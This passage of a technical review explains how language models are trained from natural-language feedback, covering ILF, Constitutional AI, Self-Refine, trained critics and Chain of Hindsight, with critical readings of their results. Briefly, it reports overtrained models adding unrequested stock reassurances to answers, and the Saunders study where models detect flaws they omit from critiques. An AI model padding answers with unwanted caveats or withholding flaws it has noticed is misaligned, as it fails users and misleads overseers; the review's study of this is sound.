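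The test was to pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 examples from human conversations, the bot was right 30.3 percent of the time, and adding 60,000 feedback examples raised this to 37.8 percent. With all 131,000 human examples, adding the feedback raised accuracy only from 44.7 to 45.8 percent. On average, 20,000 feedback examples helped about as much as 60,000 examples of what users said when the conversation was going well. Training the bot to imitate its own messages made it worse, even when it used only messages that users had seemed happy with. These scores measure general skill at small talk, not whether the bot stopped making the mistakes that users had pointed out.

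### Why a model writes the target

A language model, unlike this bot, composes its own text, so training it directly on complaints would teach it to write complaints. Someone has to turn the correction into an answer before training.

Instead of giving feedback, a person could write the whole answer, but that takes longer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed annotators working on short summaries of Reddit posts. Writing feedback took 182.5 seconds on average and writing an ideal summary took 195.5, so feedback saved only about 7 percent of the time. The saving is probably larger for long answers or computer programs. By 2023, the largest language models could revise a text when given comments on it, so a person could also comment and leave the rewriting to the model.

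Scheurer and colleagues built their algorithm, ILF, on this ability. One round has five steps:

1. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, receives a prompt $x$ and writes an answer $y_0$.
2. A person writes feedback $f$ on that answer, in any form they like.
3. A refinement model, $\pi_\psi$, reads the prompt, the answer and the feedback, and writes $N$ new versions, $y^1$ to $y^N$.
4. A scoring function $R$ rates the new versions, and the developer keeps the best one, $y^*$.
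5. The developer fine-tunes $\pi_\theta$ on $y^*$ as the answer to $x$.

The developer can then collect feedback on the new model's answers and start again. In the migraine example, step 3 might produce "In one trial, drug D cut the number of migraine days" along with four other attempts. Step 5 leaves out both the old answer and the user's sentence, so the model learns to give the better answer to someone who has only asked the question.

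### The derivation and its shortcuts

Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from an ideal distribution over answers, in which better answers are more probable:

$$p^*_x(y) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big).$$

This has the form of the Boltzmann formula from the robotics work, with answers as the options. The aim is to bring the model close to this distribution by minimising the forward KL divergence from $p^*_x$ to $\pi_\theta$. The only part of that divergence that depends on the model is a cross-entropy loss:

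$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p^*_x(y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible answers, and nobody can sample from $p^*_x$ directly. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing answers from an easier distribution $q_x$, called the proposal, and weighting each one to make up for the difference:

$$\sum_y p^*_x(y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p^*_x(y^i)}{q_x(y^i)} \log \pi_\theta(y^i \mid x).$$

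The closer the proposal is to the ideal distribution, the fewer samples this takes. Human feedback helps here, because a refinement written with feedback is more likely to be good than a fresh attempt. In ILF the proposal is the whole process of writing an answer, getting feedback and refining:

$$q_x(y) = \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi_\psi(y \mid x, y_0, f)\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x).$$

Sampling from $q_x$ is easy, but computing $q_x(y)$ for a given refinement would mean summing over every answer the model might have given and every comment a person might have made. Scheurer and colleagues therefore treat $q_x(y)$ as constant, reasoning that human feedback is good enough to make all the refinements about equally good. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) later call it "relatively constant" in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, which combines the group's work on summaries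 and code.

Two equally good refinements can have different probabilities, though. Suppose the refinement model writes one sentence about drug D in a third of its attempts and an equally good one in only one attempt out of thirty. The exact weight would be ten times as large for each appearance of the rarer sentence. Holding $q_x$ constant removes that compensation, so the model in training is fitted to $q_x(y)\exp(\beta R)$, rescaled, and also learns to imitate the refinement model's habits of style. This distribution has the same form as the solution to the leashed reinforcement learning objective, with the refinement process in place of the reference policy. Scheurer and colleagues reach a similar formula in an appendix that derives ILF as Bayesian inference.

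The next shortcut is to score a refinement by how well it incorporates the feedback rather than how well it answers the prompt. This assumes that the feedback covers everything that matters. A refinement that replaces "cures" as requested but invents a dosage would still get a high score. In the summary data, annotators reported that their feedback covered every important shortcoming for 92 percent of the summaries, but they were judging the original summaries and couldn't know what new errors a refinement would introduce.

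Finally, Scheurer and colleagues let $\beta$ go to infinity. With $q_x$ constant, each refinement's weight is $e^{\beta R_i}$ divided by the sum of these terms. If three refinements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 at $\beta = 1$, and 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 at $\beta = 10$. In the limit the top refinement gets all the weight, and the loss becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

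$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\mathbb{E}_x \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

Keeping only the best refinement assumes that the scorer can distinguish it from the second best, because a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.4. It also fits poorly with the stated aim of learning a diverse set of good answers, since the ideal distribution now contains only one answer per prompt. Drawing only a few refinements limits this loss of diversity. By the standard formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which Scheurer and colleagues use elsewhere, keeping the best of five moves the distribution only about 0.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) away from the proposal, so most of the refinement model's variety remains.

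### Experiments with GPT-3

ILF depends on a refinement model that can follow feedback, so Scheurer and colleagues first tested this ability with an artificial task. They gave GPT-3 models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones and change nothing else. Only an exact match with the target sentence counted, so a model failed if it left in a word it was asked to remove or changed anything else. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, the 6.7-billion model 8.2 percent, and the smaller ones less than 2 percent. FeedME, a version of the largest model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, did no better, at 35.8 percent. These models are long out of date, but the task is a strict test of fidelity to feedback.

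For the main experiment, annotators read 5,000 Reddit posts with summaries by FeedME. For each summary, they described the most important shortcoming and wrote an ideal summary of their own. FeedME then used the feedback to write five refinements of each summary. OpenAI didn't allow outside researchers to fine-tune FeedME, so Scheurer and colleagues instead trained the original GPT-3 on the refinements.

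Human evaluators compared the results with the human-written summaries. A win rate of 50 percent means they liked both equally. Scheurer and colleagues ran two such evaluations with different sets of competing summaries, so the columns below aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Win rate against human summaries, main evaluation | Separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME | 22.5% | not included |
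| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's original summaries | 27.3% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| FeedME, best of 64 | higher than all of the above | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 | not included | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms training on human summaries. The lead is 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the safer conclusion is that the two did about equally well. That is still surprising, because evaluators clearly preferred the human summaries themselves to the refinements.

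The row for FeedME's original summaries is more useful for judging the feedback, because those summaries were never corrected. Training on them gave a win rate of 27.3 percent, so more than half of ILF's improvement over FeedME would have come without any feedback. With 100 examples, training on either refinements or uncorrected summaries gave a win rate of 19.6 percent, lower than FeedME's.

The last two rows use a reward model, trained on annotators' choices between pairs of summaries, to score 64 summaries of each post and keep the best. Combined with ILF, this selection reached 50.8 percent, level with the human summaries. That was 5.7 points higher than best-of-64 sampling from FeedME, and Scheurer and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn different things from language feedback and from comparisons. But they didn't apply the same selection to GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries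 or on uncorrected ones, so some of the 5.7 points may come from fine-tuning in general and not from the feedback.

### Asking a model whether the feedback was incorporated

To choose among the five refinements, Scheurer and colleagues used FeedME as a judge. The prompt contained the post, the original summary, the feedback and one refinement, followed by a question such as "Does this new summary incorporate the feedback provided? Answer Yes or No." The score was the probability of "Yes" as a share of the total for both answers:

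$$R = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

The judge's choice beat a randomly picked refinement between 50 and 58 percent of the time, depending on which of five prompts it used. Scheurer and colleagues averaged the scores from all five, which gave a win rate of 56 percent. Always picking the longest refinement, without looking at the feedback, won 65 percent of the time.

Picking the longest refinement worked well on this data because 77 percent of the feedback was about coverage, usually something important that the summary had left out. The original summaries were also short, averaging 29 tokens against 41 for the annotators' own, and a longer refinement was more likely to include what was missing. The same rule would work badly for the migraine answer, where the user has no complaint about the length. A judge that reads the feedback is a more general method, but it picks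 the better refinement only 56 percent of the time, far from the perfect scorer that an infinite $\beta$ assumes.

The judge also has to pick a winner every time, so one of the five refinements becomes a training target even if all of them ignored the feedback. None of the five prompts has the judge check whether the refinement kept the parts of the summary that nobody complained about.

### How often the refinements made the requested change

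For 500 posts held back from training, Scheurer and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether each refined summary addressed the most important point in the feedback. Evaluators separately ranked the same kinds of summary against the originals for quality.

| Summary | Deals with the main point of the feedback | Preferred to the original summary |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without feedback | 30.8% | 59.4% |
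| Refinement with feedback, picked at random from five | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Refinement with feedback, picked by the judge | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Human summary, written from scratch | 74.0% | 83.2% |

The baseline, in the first row, is 30.8 percent. FeedME fixed the main problem that often when told only to write a better summary, either by chance or because the problem was obvious. Seeing the feedback added about 19 percentage points, and selection added another 8. Even the selected refinements missed the corrector's main point 43 percent of the time.

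Annotators already knew what they thought was missing when they wrote the ideal summaries. Scheurer and colleagues point out that these annotators weren't given the feedback, but the same person had written both, with the feedback task listed first. On that view, the 74 percent figure for human summaries is surprisingly low. Annotators had only 48 tokens for each summary, and the crowdworkers who checked the summaries may have understood the feedback differently from the person who wrote it. Either would keep even a faithful refinement model from reaching 100 percent.

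If the training refinements were like these, around 2,100 of the 5,000 targets lacked the change the corrector most wanted. Fine-tuning provides no way to separate them from the rest.

Quality rose anyway, partly because a summary can improve in ways the corrector didn't mention. The refinement prompt encouraged this by asking for an "excellent" summary that was better than the original and also incorporated the feedback, so the model could rewrite everything. Refinements made without any feedback beat the originals 59.4 percent of the time, a margin over 50 percent about half as large as that of the refinements the judge selected.

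The nature of the task probably helped too. A comment that a summary should mention somebody's apology is of no use for the next post. Thousands of such comments teach a general habit, such as including more of the story, and a refinement can teach that habit even if it leaves out the apology. Flawed refinements would do more harm with the migraine correction. If two in five refinements still said that a drug "cures" a disease on the strength of one trial, training would reinforce the claim that users had objected to.

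Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements worked as well as the better-written human summaries because a model can more easily imitate text that resembles its own. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3's average loss per token was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries. But the ILF model ended up further from the original GPT-3 than the model trained on human summaries did, with a reverse KL divergence of 1.10 nats against 0.55 on text generated without a prompt. Scheurer and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they think this larger change may account for some of ILF's success.

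### Feedback from researchers and from crowdworkers

In a smaller version of the experiment in 2022, the researchers wrote the feedback on 100 summaries themselves. Refinements written with feedback beat the original summaries 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for those written without it, a gap of about 10 points. With feedback from crowdworkers, the gap was 4.5 points. Fine-tuning on 100 refinements was enough to beat FeedME in 2022 but not in 2023.

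The researchers' comments usually described what the summary should contain, as their instructions asked. The crowdworkers only had to describe the worst shortcoming, in whatever way they liked. This difference affected a selection method that worked in 2022 and failed in 2023. The method used a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and picked the refinement whose vector was closest to that of the feedback. A good refinement resembles a comment such as "it should mention that she apologised", but not one such as "too vague". On the crowdworkers' feedback, the method won 48.3 percent of the time against random selection, no better than chance.

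This fits the idea that counterfactual feedback is easier to turn into a target than a critique is. But the comparison isn't controlled, because nobody gave the same refinement model both kinds of comment on the same summaries. The two versions also used different prompts, training settings and test sets, and in 2022 the researchers both wrote the feedback and rated the summaries.

### Programs and unit tests

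Refinements to computer code can be chosen more strictly, because a developer can run them. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to short Python exercises, each with three unit tests that run the program on a given input and check the output. They used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues had a model generate 30 programs for each exercise and kept the exercises on which all 30 failed. For each of these, people picked one faulty program, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired it with as few edits as possible. The model was too small to follow such comments well, so Chen and colleagues trained a second copy to follow them, using the human repairs for 44 exercises. This copy then wrote 30 refinements for each of 128 other exercises. For 78 of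 those, at least one refinement passed all the tests, and they trained the original model on one passing program for each.

Asking for minimal repairs matters for fidelity. The refinement model was trained on examples that left the working parts unchanged, whereas the summary prompt had encouraged a complete rewrite.

The table gives results on 100 new exercises. "Pass@1" is the chance that a single program passes all the tests, and "pass@10" is the chance that at least one of ten does.

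| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the exercises | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements that passed the tests (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

A 3-point lead over human repairs means little with 100 exercises. The gap between ILF and the reference solutions is more interesting, because both sets contained correct programs for the same exercises. Chen and colleagues found that more of the reference solutions were highly improbable under the model, and suspect this made them harder to learn from. Human repairs, which started from the model's own programs, did nearly as well as the model's refinements. That fits the explanation for the summaries, and suggests that a person's direct edit makes a good training target when it stays close to the original.

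A test checks what a program does, so a confident comment or plausible variable names can't influence the result. It can also reject every candidate, as happened with 50 of the 128 exercises. The summary experiment couldn't do this, so all 5,000 posts stayed in the training set whether or not a refinement had fixed anything. But rejecting every candidate kept the corrections that were hardest for the refinement model out of the training set. Chen and colleagues found that the model did worse when the feedback named more bugs, so the lost exercises probably included many of the complicated ones.

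Tests also miss errors. One exercise asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and the faulty program added up the three lowest numbers. The corrector explained that it should ignore negative numbers and zero. But the example test used the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, which has no negatives or zeros, so the faulty program would return the right answer, 37, and pass. A refinement that excluded negatives but not zero would also pass, despite ignoring half of the correction. Tests don't measure whether a program has become slower or harder to read unless somebody has written a test for that.

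Chen and colleagues point out that a model can write a program that passes every test without using the feedback, since it might have found a different solution or been able to repair the program unaided. To check, they shuffled the comments so that each program was paired with feedback on another one. Pass@10 fell from 13.8 to 4.0 percent, so the model was using the feedback, though a few of its successes didn't depend on it. They ran this check on CodeGen-Mono before training it to refine programs. The trained copy, which wrote the actual targets, had a pass@10 of 47 percent, and the check doesn't show how much of that was due to the feedback.

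### New outputs need new feedback

A correction applies to a particular output, and the model's faults change as it is trained. Hancock and colleagues found a small benefit from collecting new feedback after retraining. They retrained one bot after its first 20,000 pieces of feedback, then collected 20,000 more on the new version. It did 0.4 points better than a bot trained on 40,000 pieces collected all at once. Retraining midway made no difference when they collected ordinary conversation examples, which aren't about the bot's mistakes.

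Scheurer and colleagues tried up to three rounds of ILF with 100 refinements in each. Training in stages on three rounds was no better than training once on 300 first-round refinements, with a win rate of 50.9 percent. Training GPT-3 from scratch on the pooled refinements from all three rounds gave a win rate of 55.6 percent against the same baseline. They suspect that a model trained in stages forgets what it learned earlier. But pooling gave no benefit with two rounds, so the evidence that repeated feedback helps is weak.

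Each round also requires people to write new comments. In the code experiment, a comment and its repair took 27 minutes and cost 23 dollars on average. In *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a 2023 summary of both projects, the researchers say that this keeps ILF from being a drop-in replacement for training with a reward model. A reward model can score new outputs without annotators, whereas ILF needs a person's comment on every output it refines. The researchers also acknowledge that they hadn't shown that ILF needs less data than other methods. They hoped that language models would eventually write the comments, although model-written feedback had produced worse results than human feedback in the code experiment.

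## Replacing the human corrector with a model, 2022–2026

People working at the pace of Scheurer and colleagues' annotators would need more than 9,000 hours to comment once on each of 180,000 answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a language model write the comments instead. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label any harmful answers.

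### Critique and revision under a written principle

The method starts with a model that Bai and colleagues had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Its supervised stage has six steps:

1. The model receives a prompt meant to draw out harmful content and writes a response. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The software picks one of 16 written principles at random. Each consists of an instruction for criticising a response and an instruction for revising it.
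3. Following the first instruction, the model writes a critique. In the example, it objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
4. Following the second, the model rewrites its response, and now advises against the hacking.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 on the new response, for four revisions in all.
6. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, each paired with the original prompt.

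In their overview, the last step trains the model only on the final revision, but in their method section it trains the model on the revisions from every round. Both versions leave the critiques out of the training data, as ILF does.

People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. Four rounds of revision for each prompt produced more than 730,000 revised answers. Bai and colleagues also mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the new model useful.

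"Constitutional AI" measured the effect of repeated revision with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The researchers read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and that later improvements were harder to see. They warn that the reward model becomes less reliable at high scores, so the later gains may be smaller than they look. Using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness scores.

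Bai and colleagues then tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models did worse, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Most of the improvement probably came from the revision instruction, which already told the model to remove harmful content. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a revision would have been much the same without the critique, the critique is weak evidence of why the text changed.

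In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on people's harmlessness judgements. It became less harmful than both only after a second stage, in which a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles.

### A principle in place of an objection

When a user objects to the word "cures", developers learn something about what that user wants, but a model's critique shows them only how the model interprets a principle that someone else wrote.

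Suppose a developer writes the principle "Point out medical claims that are stronger than their evidence." A model could apply it to the migraine answer, find "cures" and choose a weaker verb. But the user also said that drug D cut migraine days in one trial. Without that fact, the model can only write something vaguer, such as "Drug D may help some people with migraine", or invent a trial.

With a principle, the developer states the scope and the reason for a correction in advance, and the model guesses the fault and the replacement, which is the reverse of correction by a human.

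A model can still go beyond the stated scope. After too much second-stage training, some of Bai and colleagues' models added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

The researchers chose the principles ad hoc and recommended that a larger group develop them for real use. The choice matters because the principles, along with a few worked examples, contained all the human guidance about harm. Generating more revisions adds no information about what any particular user objects to.

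### Spotting a flaw and stating it

A model may also detect flaws that it leaves out of its critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries, each answering a question about a passage. People found the models' critiques less helpful than human ones. Larger models criticised their own summaries better than smaller models did, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to fault.

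The researchers also trained the same models to estimate the probability that an answer contained a flaw, which let them compare how well the models detected flaws with how well they described them. A model wrote two answers to the same question. One selection method kept the answer with the lower flaw probability. The other had the model critique each answer and kept the answer whose critique a person judged less severe. If the probabilities pick better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't describe.

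The probabilities did better on the summaries and logic puzzles, while the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions, where the right answer was known. On the summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation for part of it. A model might recognise an annotator's style and have learned that this annotator's summaries are often flawed, without finding the flaw in the summary it is judging.

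On the summaries, then, a developer who kept the model's critique and discarded its flaw probability could lose information.

Large models wrote better revisions of the summaries with a critique than without one, but only when the software chose the most helpful of several critiques. Writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. Small models gained little or nothing from either method.

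### When a model can correct itself

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger benefits without any training. One model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The prompts include examples of specific, usable comments, such as advice to replace a slow loop with a formula.

Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. In dialogue, the reported rise from 25.4 to 74.6 gives the two sides of a head-to-head comparison, which the refined replies won about three times in four.

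In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested reasoning more thoroughly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review their own answers, with and without the correct answers available to the software running the test. When they were available, the software stopped the review as soon as the model's answer was right.

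| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, without correct answers | After review, with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The version with correct answers can't lower the score, because the model never revises a right answer. Without this protection, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its mathematics answers, and its changes more often spoiled a right answer than fixed a wrong one. On the common-sense test, the wrong options often looked relevant, and an instruction to look for problems may have pushed the model towards them.

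Huang and colleagues also re-examined a *Self-Refine* task in which a model must write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the request for feedback did. With these prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0 percent of the concepts at first and 61.1 percent after correcting itself. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the initial prompt, the model covered 81.8 percent at first and 75.1 percent after correcting itself. The earlier improvement had come at least partly from the researchers, who made the requirement clear only in the feedback request.

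The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues found almost no improvement in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction may work for style and safety, where models judge their own answers well. A model can improve its answer when the fault is easier to recognise than to avoid, as with a missing concept or a rude sentence. It can also improve when it receives new information, such as a stated requirement, a test result or a user's objection. It is least likely to improve when it has to check a plausible argument using only the knowledge that produced the argument.

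Even when reviewing helps, other uses of the extra computation may help more. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another answered 83.0 percent of school mathematics questions correctly, using nine answers per question. Taking the most common of nine independent answers was correct 88.2 percent of the time.

These models are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence of how well models reason in 2026. The general question also remained in dispute. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is about a "blind spot" in self-correction. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists *Self-Refine* among the ways to improve an answer by using more computation on it.

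*HelpSteer3* more recently tested a 70-billion-parameter model from the chip maker NVIDIA by prompting it to criticise and edit its own answers. This raised the model's score on a set of simple requests from 57.6 to 64.6. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, barely changed, going from 85.0 to 84.6.

Huang and colleagues' advice on fair prompts also influenced *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). The paper uses *Self-Refine* as a baseline, but with generic requests for feedback, because task-specific requests can inflate the results.

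According to *HelpSteer3*, developers usually teach models to reason before answering by training them on problems that software can check, such as mathematics and code. The software provides the outside information that was missing from Huang and colleagues' experiment. Nothing comparable can check whether an answer was what a particular user wanted.

### Trained critics and editors

Researchers have also trained separate models to give the corrections. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) built a critic for agents that follow instructions in three simulated settings: a kitchen (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and city streets (Touchdown).

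GPT-4 read descriptions of an agent's behaviour, 20 steps at a time, and listed the steps that had helped with the task. A much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, learned to make the same yes-or-no judgement about each step. This model then selected useful actions from the agent's new attempts, and the agent trained on those actions. For comparison, another agent trained on actions that GPT-4 itself had proposed, with the same limit on GPT-4 output.

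| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Plus actions proposed by GPT-4 | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Plus the agent's own actions, chosen by the critic | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| Plus two further rounds in the test environments | 76.5% | 50.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-4 acting alone completed fewer than 4 percent of the tasks, but its judgements were good enough to train a useful critic. The largest gains came when the critic judged the agent's attempts in the test environments, which required no further GPT-4 calls or demonstrations.

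The agent's training uses only the critic's yes or no, despite the words "language feedback" in the name. This preserves only one of the five parts of a correction, the part about what may stay. It can't teach the agent an action that the agent never tries. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version of the critic that explains its judgements, with only a small loss of accuracy, but the explanations are for people to check and the agent doesn't learn from them.

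*HelpSteer3* uses one model to write feedback on a response and another to edit it. The training data included human feedback on 81,642 responses and human edits of 14,461. When the system improves an answer, the feedback model writes ten comments, and the editing model receives up to three that don't call the answer perfect.

The editor model, fine-tuned on human edits, still copied about 30 percent of responses unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. The researchers suspect that the training loss encouraged this. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that copies everything already predicts most of the target correctly. They then trained a reward model to score good edits above unchanged answers and edits that ignored the feedback. Reinforcement learning with this reward stopped the copying.

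With both trained models, the score on Arena Hard rose from 85.0 to 87.0, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way. An editor trained without feedback scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 for an equivalent editor that had feedback, but it did better on the simple requests, at 67.4 against 64.4. General polishing seems to be enough for simple requests, while specific comments help with difficult ones.

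The researchers also trained models on the system's edited answers, which puts the corrections into the weights. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. But the edited answers began as drafts from the NVIDIA model, so Llama may have gained mostly from imitating a stronger model. The NVIDIA model itself rose from 85.0 to 88.4 after training on the edited answers. Some of that rise may have come from selection, because the system also chose the best of several edited drafts. Choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts gave a score of 88.5.

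Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use the wording more directly. Their simulated robots learn from a few expert demonstrations and many flawed ones. For each action, a set of hand-written rules produces a short label describing progress on the task, whether the action was good, and how the robot should move. A small language model, the captioner, learns to predict this label from the situation and the action. The researchers then freeze the captioner and use it to train the robot's policy with an extra loss:

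$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}} = \big[\bar{\ell}(\hat a) - \bar{\ell}(a^E)\big]_+.$$

Here $\bar{\ell}(\hat a)$ is the captioner's average loss per token on the expert's labels when given the actions the policy chose, and $\bar{\ell}(a^E)$ is the same loss when given the expert's actions. The brackets replace negative values with zero. If the two losses are 0.9 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.5. The policy can reduce the penalty by choosing actions that the captioner would describe as it describes the expert's.

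On a task where a robot puts a lid on a box, plain imitation of the expert succeeded 54.8 percent of the time, and adding the language loss raised this to 80.4 percent. Reducing each label to a single reward gave 63.6 percent. Replacing the sentences with three categories, for progress, quality and movement, gave 82.0 percent, so dividing the label into parts mattered more on this task than writing it in full sentences. Full sentences did better than categories when the robot had to push two blocks, with a success rate of 47.2 percent compared with 40.4 percent.

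The labels had to be accurate. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them for the box task, the robot succeeded 55.2 percent of the time, about the same as when the rule-based labels were shuffled at random (55.6 percent). o4-mini's labels for how the robot should move matched the rule-based ones only 18.8 percent of the time. Its labels worked better with a larger captioner, and with another type of policy they slightly outperformed the rule-based ones. Yang and colleagues still found their rules the most reliable source of labels, but those rules depend on people first deciding which features of each task matter.

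### What people can add

A model corrector is faster than a human one and easy to redirect, since a developer can change a principle and generate new revisions without hiring anyone. Outsiders can also read 16 principles more easily than the tens of thousands of human labels that usually shape a model, though they still can't tell from the list how the model will interpret it.

Human correctors disagree with one another. *HelpSteer3* collected comments from three to five people on each answer and kept the three whose overall ratings agreed most, having found that the outliers were usually mistaken. A model that follows the same instructions throughout may be more consistent, but if it misinterprets a principle, it can repeat the mistake in thousands of training targets. Filtering people for agreement can also discard correct comments, because the only annotator who knows that drug D's trial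 didn't test for a cure could look like an outlier.

Human correctors are worth the expense when they know something the model doesn't. In the wifi example, the request and the response contain nearly everything needed to see the problem. But the migraine user may have read the trial, may be writing a leaflet for patients, or may know what kind of answer they wanted, and more rounds of self-critique can't recover those facts. The case for a model corrector is therefore good for faults visible in the text, especially where developers can test its judgement, but much weaker for corrections that depend on a user's knowledge or wishes.

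A model can also suggest critiques and leave the decision to a person. Saunders and colleagues asked some annotators to write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other annotators, acting as reviewers, found the flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time when they could see eight model-written critiques. The suggestions didn't noticeably lower the reviewers' standards. The annotators who wrote the summaries judged 71 percent of the critiques made with help valid, compared with 73 percent of those made without it. The reviewers could check each suggestion against the passage being summarized. An annotator who reviews a critique of the migraine answer can look up the trial in the same way, but would have to ask the user what the answer was for.

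## Training on the words of the feedback themselves, 2023–2025

ILF and Constitutional AI use feedback to produce a better answer and then leave the feedback out of training. A developer can instead put the feedback $f$ in the model's input, next to the prompt $x$, and train the model to produce an answer $y$ that fits it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)\big].$$

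The model doesn't learn to write complaints, because the feedback is in the input and not in the target. Tayal and colleagues put such methods at the top of their compression spectrum and describe them as training on revised answers. But ALT and the feedback-conditional policy, both described below, pair the feedback with the answer it is about, so a complaint goes with a bad answer and praise with a good one. After training, the developer gives the model the praise they want its next answer to receive.

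### A bad answer and a good one in the same text

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two answers to the same question into one training text. Their example asks how to explain neural networks to a six-year-old, continues with "Bad:" and a poor answer, and ends with "Good:" and a better one. The model can therefore see the poor answer while it learns to predict the better one. The loss skips the words of the feedback:

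$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i}).$$

Here $z$ is the whole text, and $m_i$ is 0 for feedback tokens and 1 for answer tokens. The two answers in a pair are often similar, so a model could do well by copying the first. To discourage copying, Liu and colleagues hid up to 5 percent of the earlier tokens at random.

Liu and colleagues used templates to turn existing human ratings of answers, dialogues and summaries into phrases such as "a bad summary is" and "a better summary is", so nobody wrote feedback for the experiment. They had 75 people compare the resulting model with models trained in other ways. The table shows the share of comparisons each side won, and the rest were ties.

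| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight / other | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight / other |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers only | 44.0% / 28.2% | 39.4% / 19.1% |
| Fine-tuning on single answers, each after its label | 42.3% / 29.6% | 36.8% / 22.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on bad answers | 61.7% / 21.4% | 56.0% / 13.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 45.3% / 30.8% | 36.9% / 23.4% |

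The second row suggests that the model benefits from seeing both answers together, beyond what it learns from the labels. But the method needs a large enough model, and did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with small ones.
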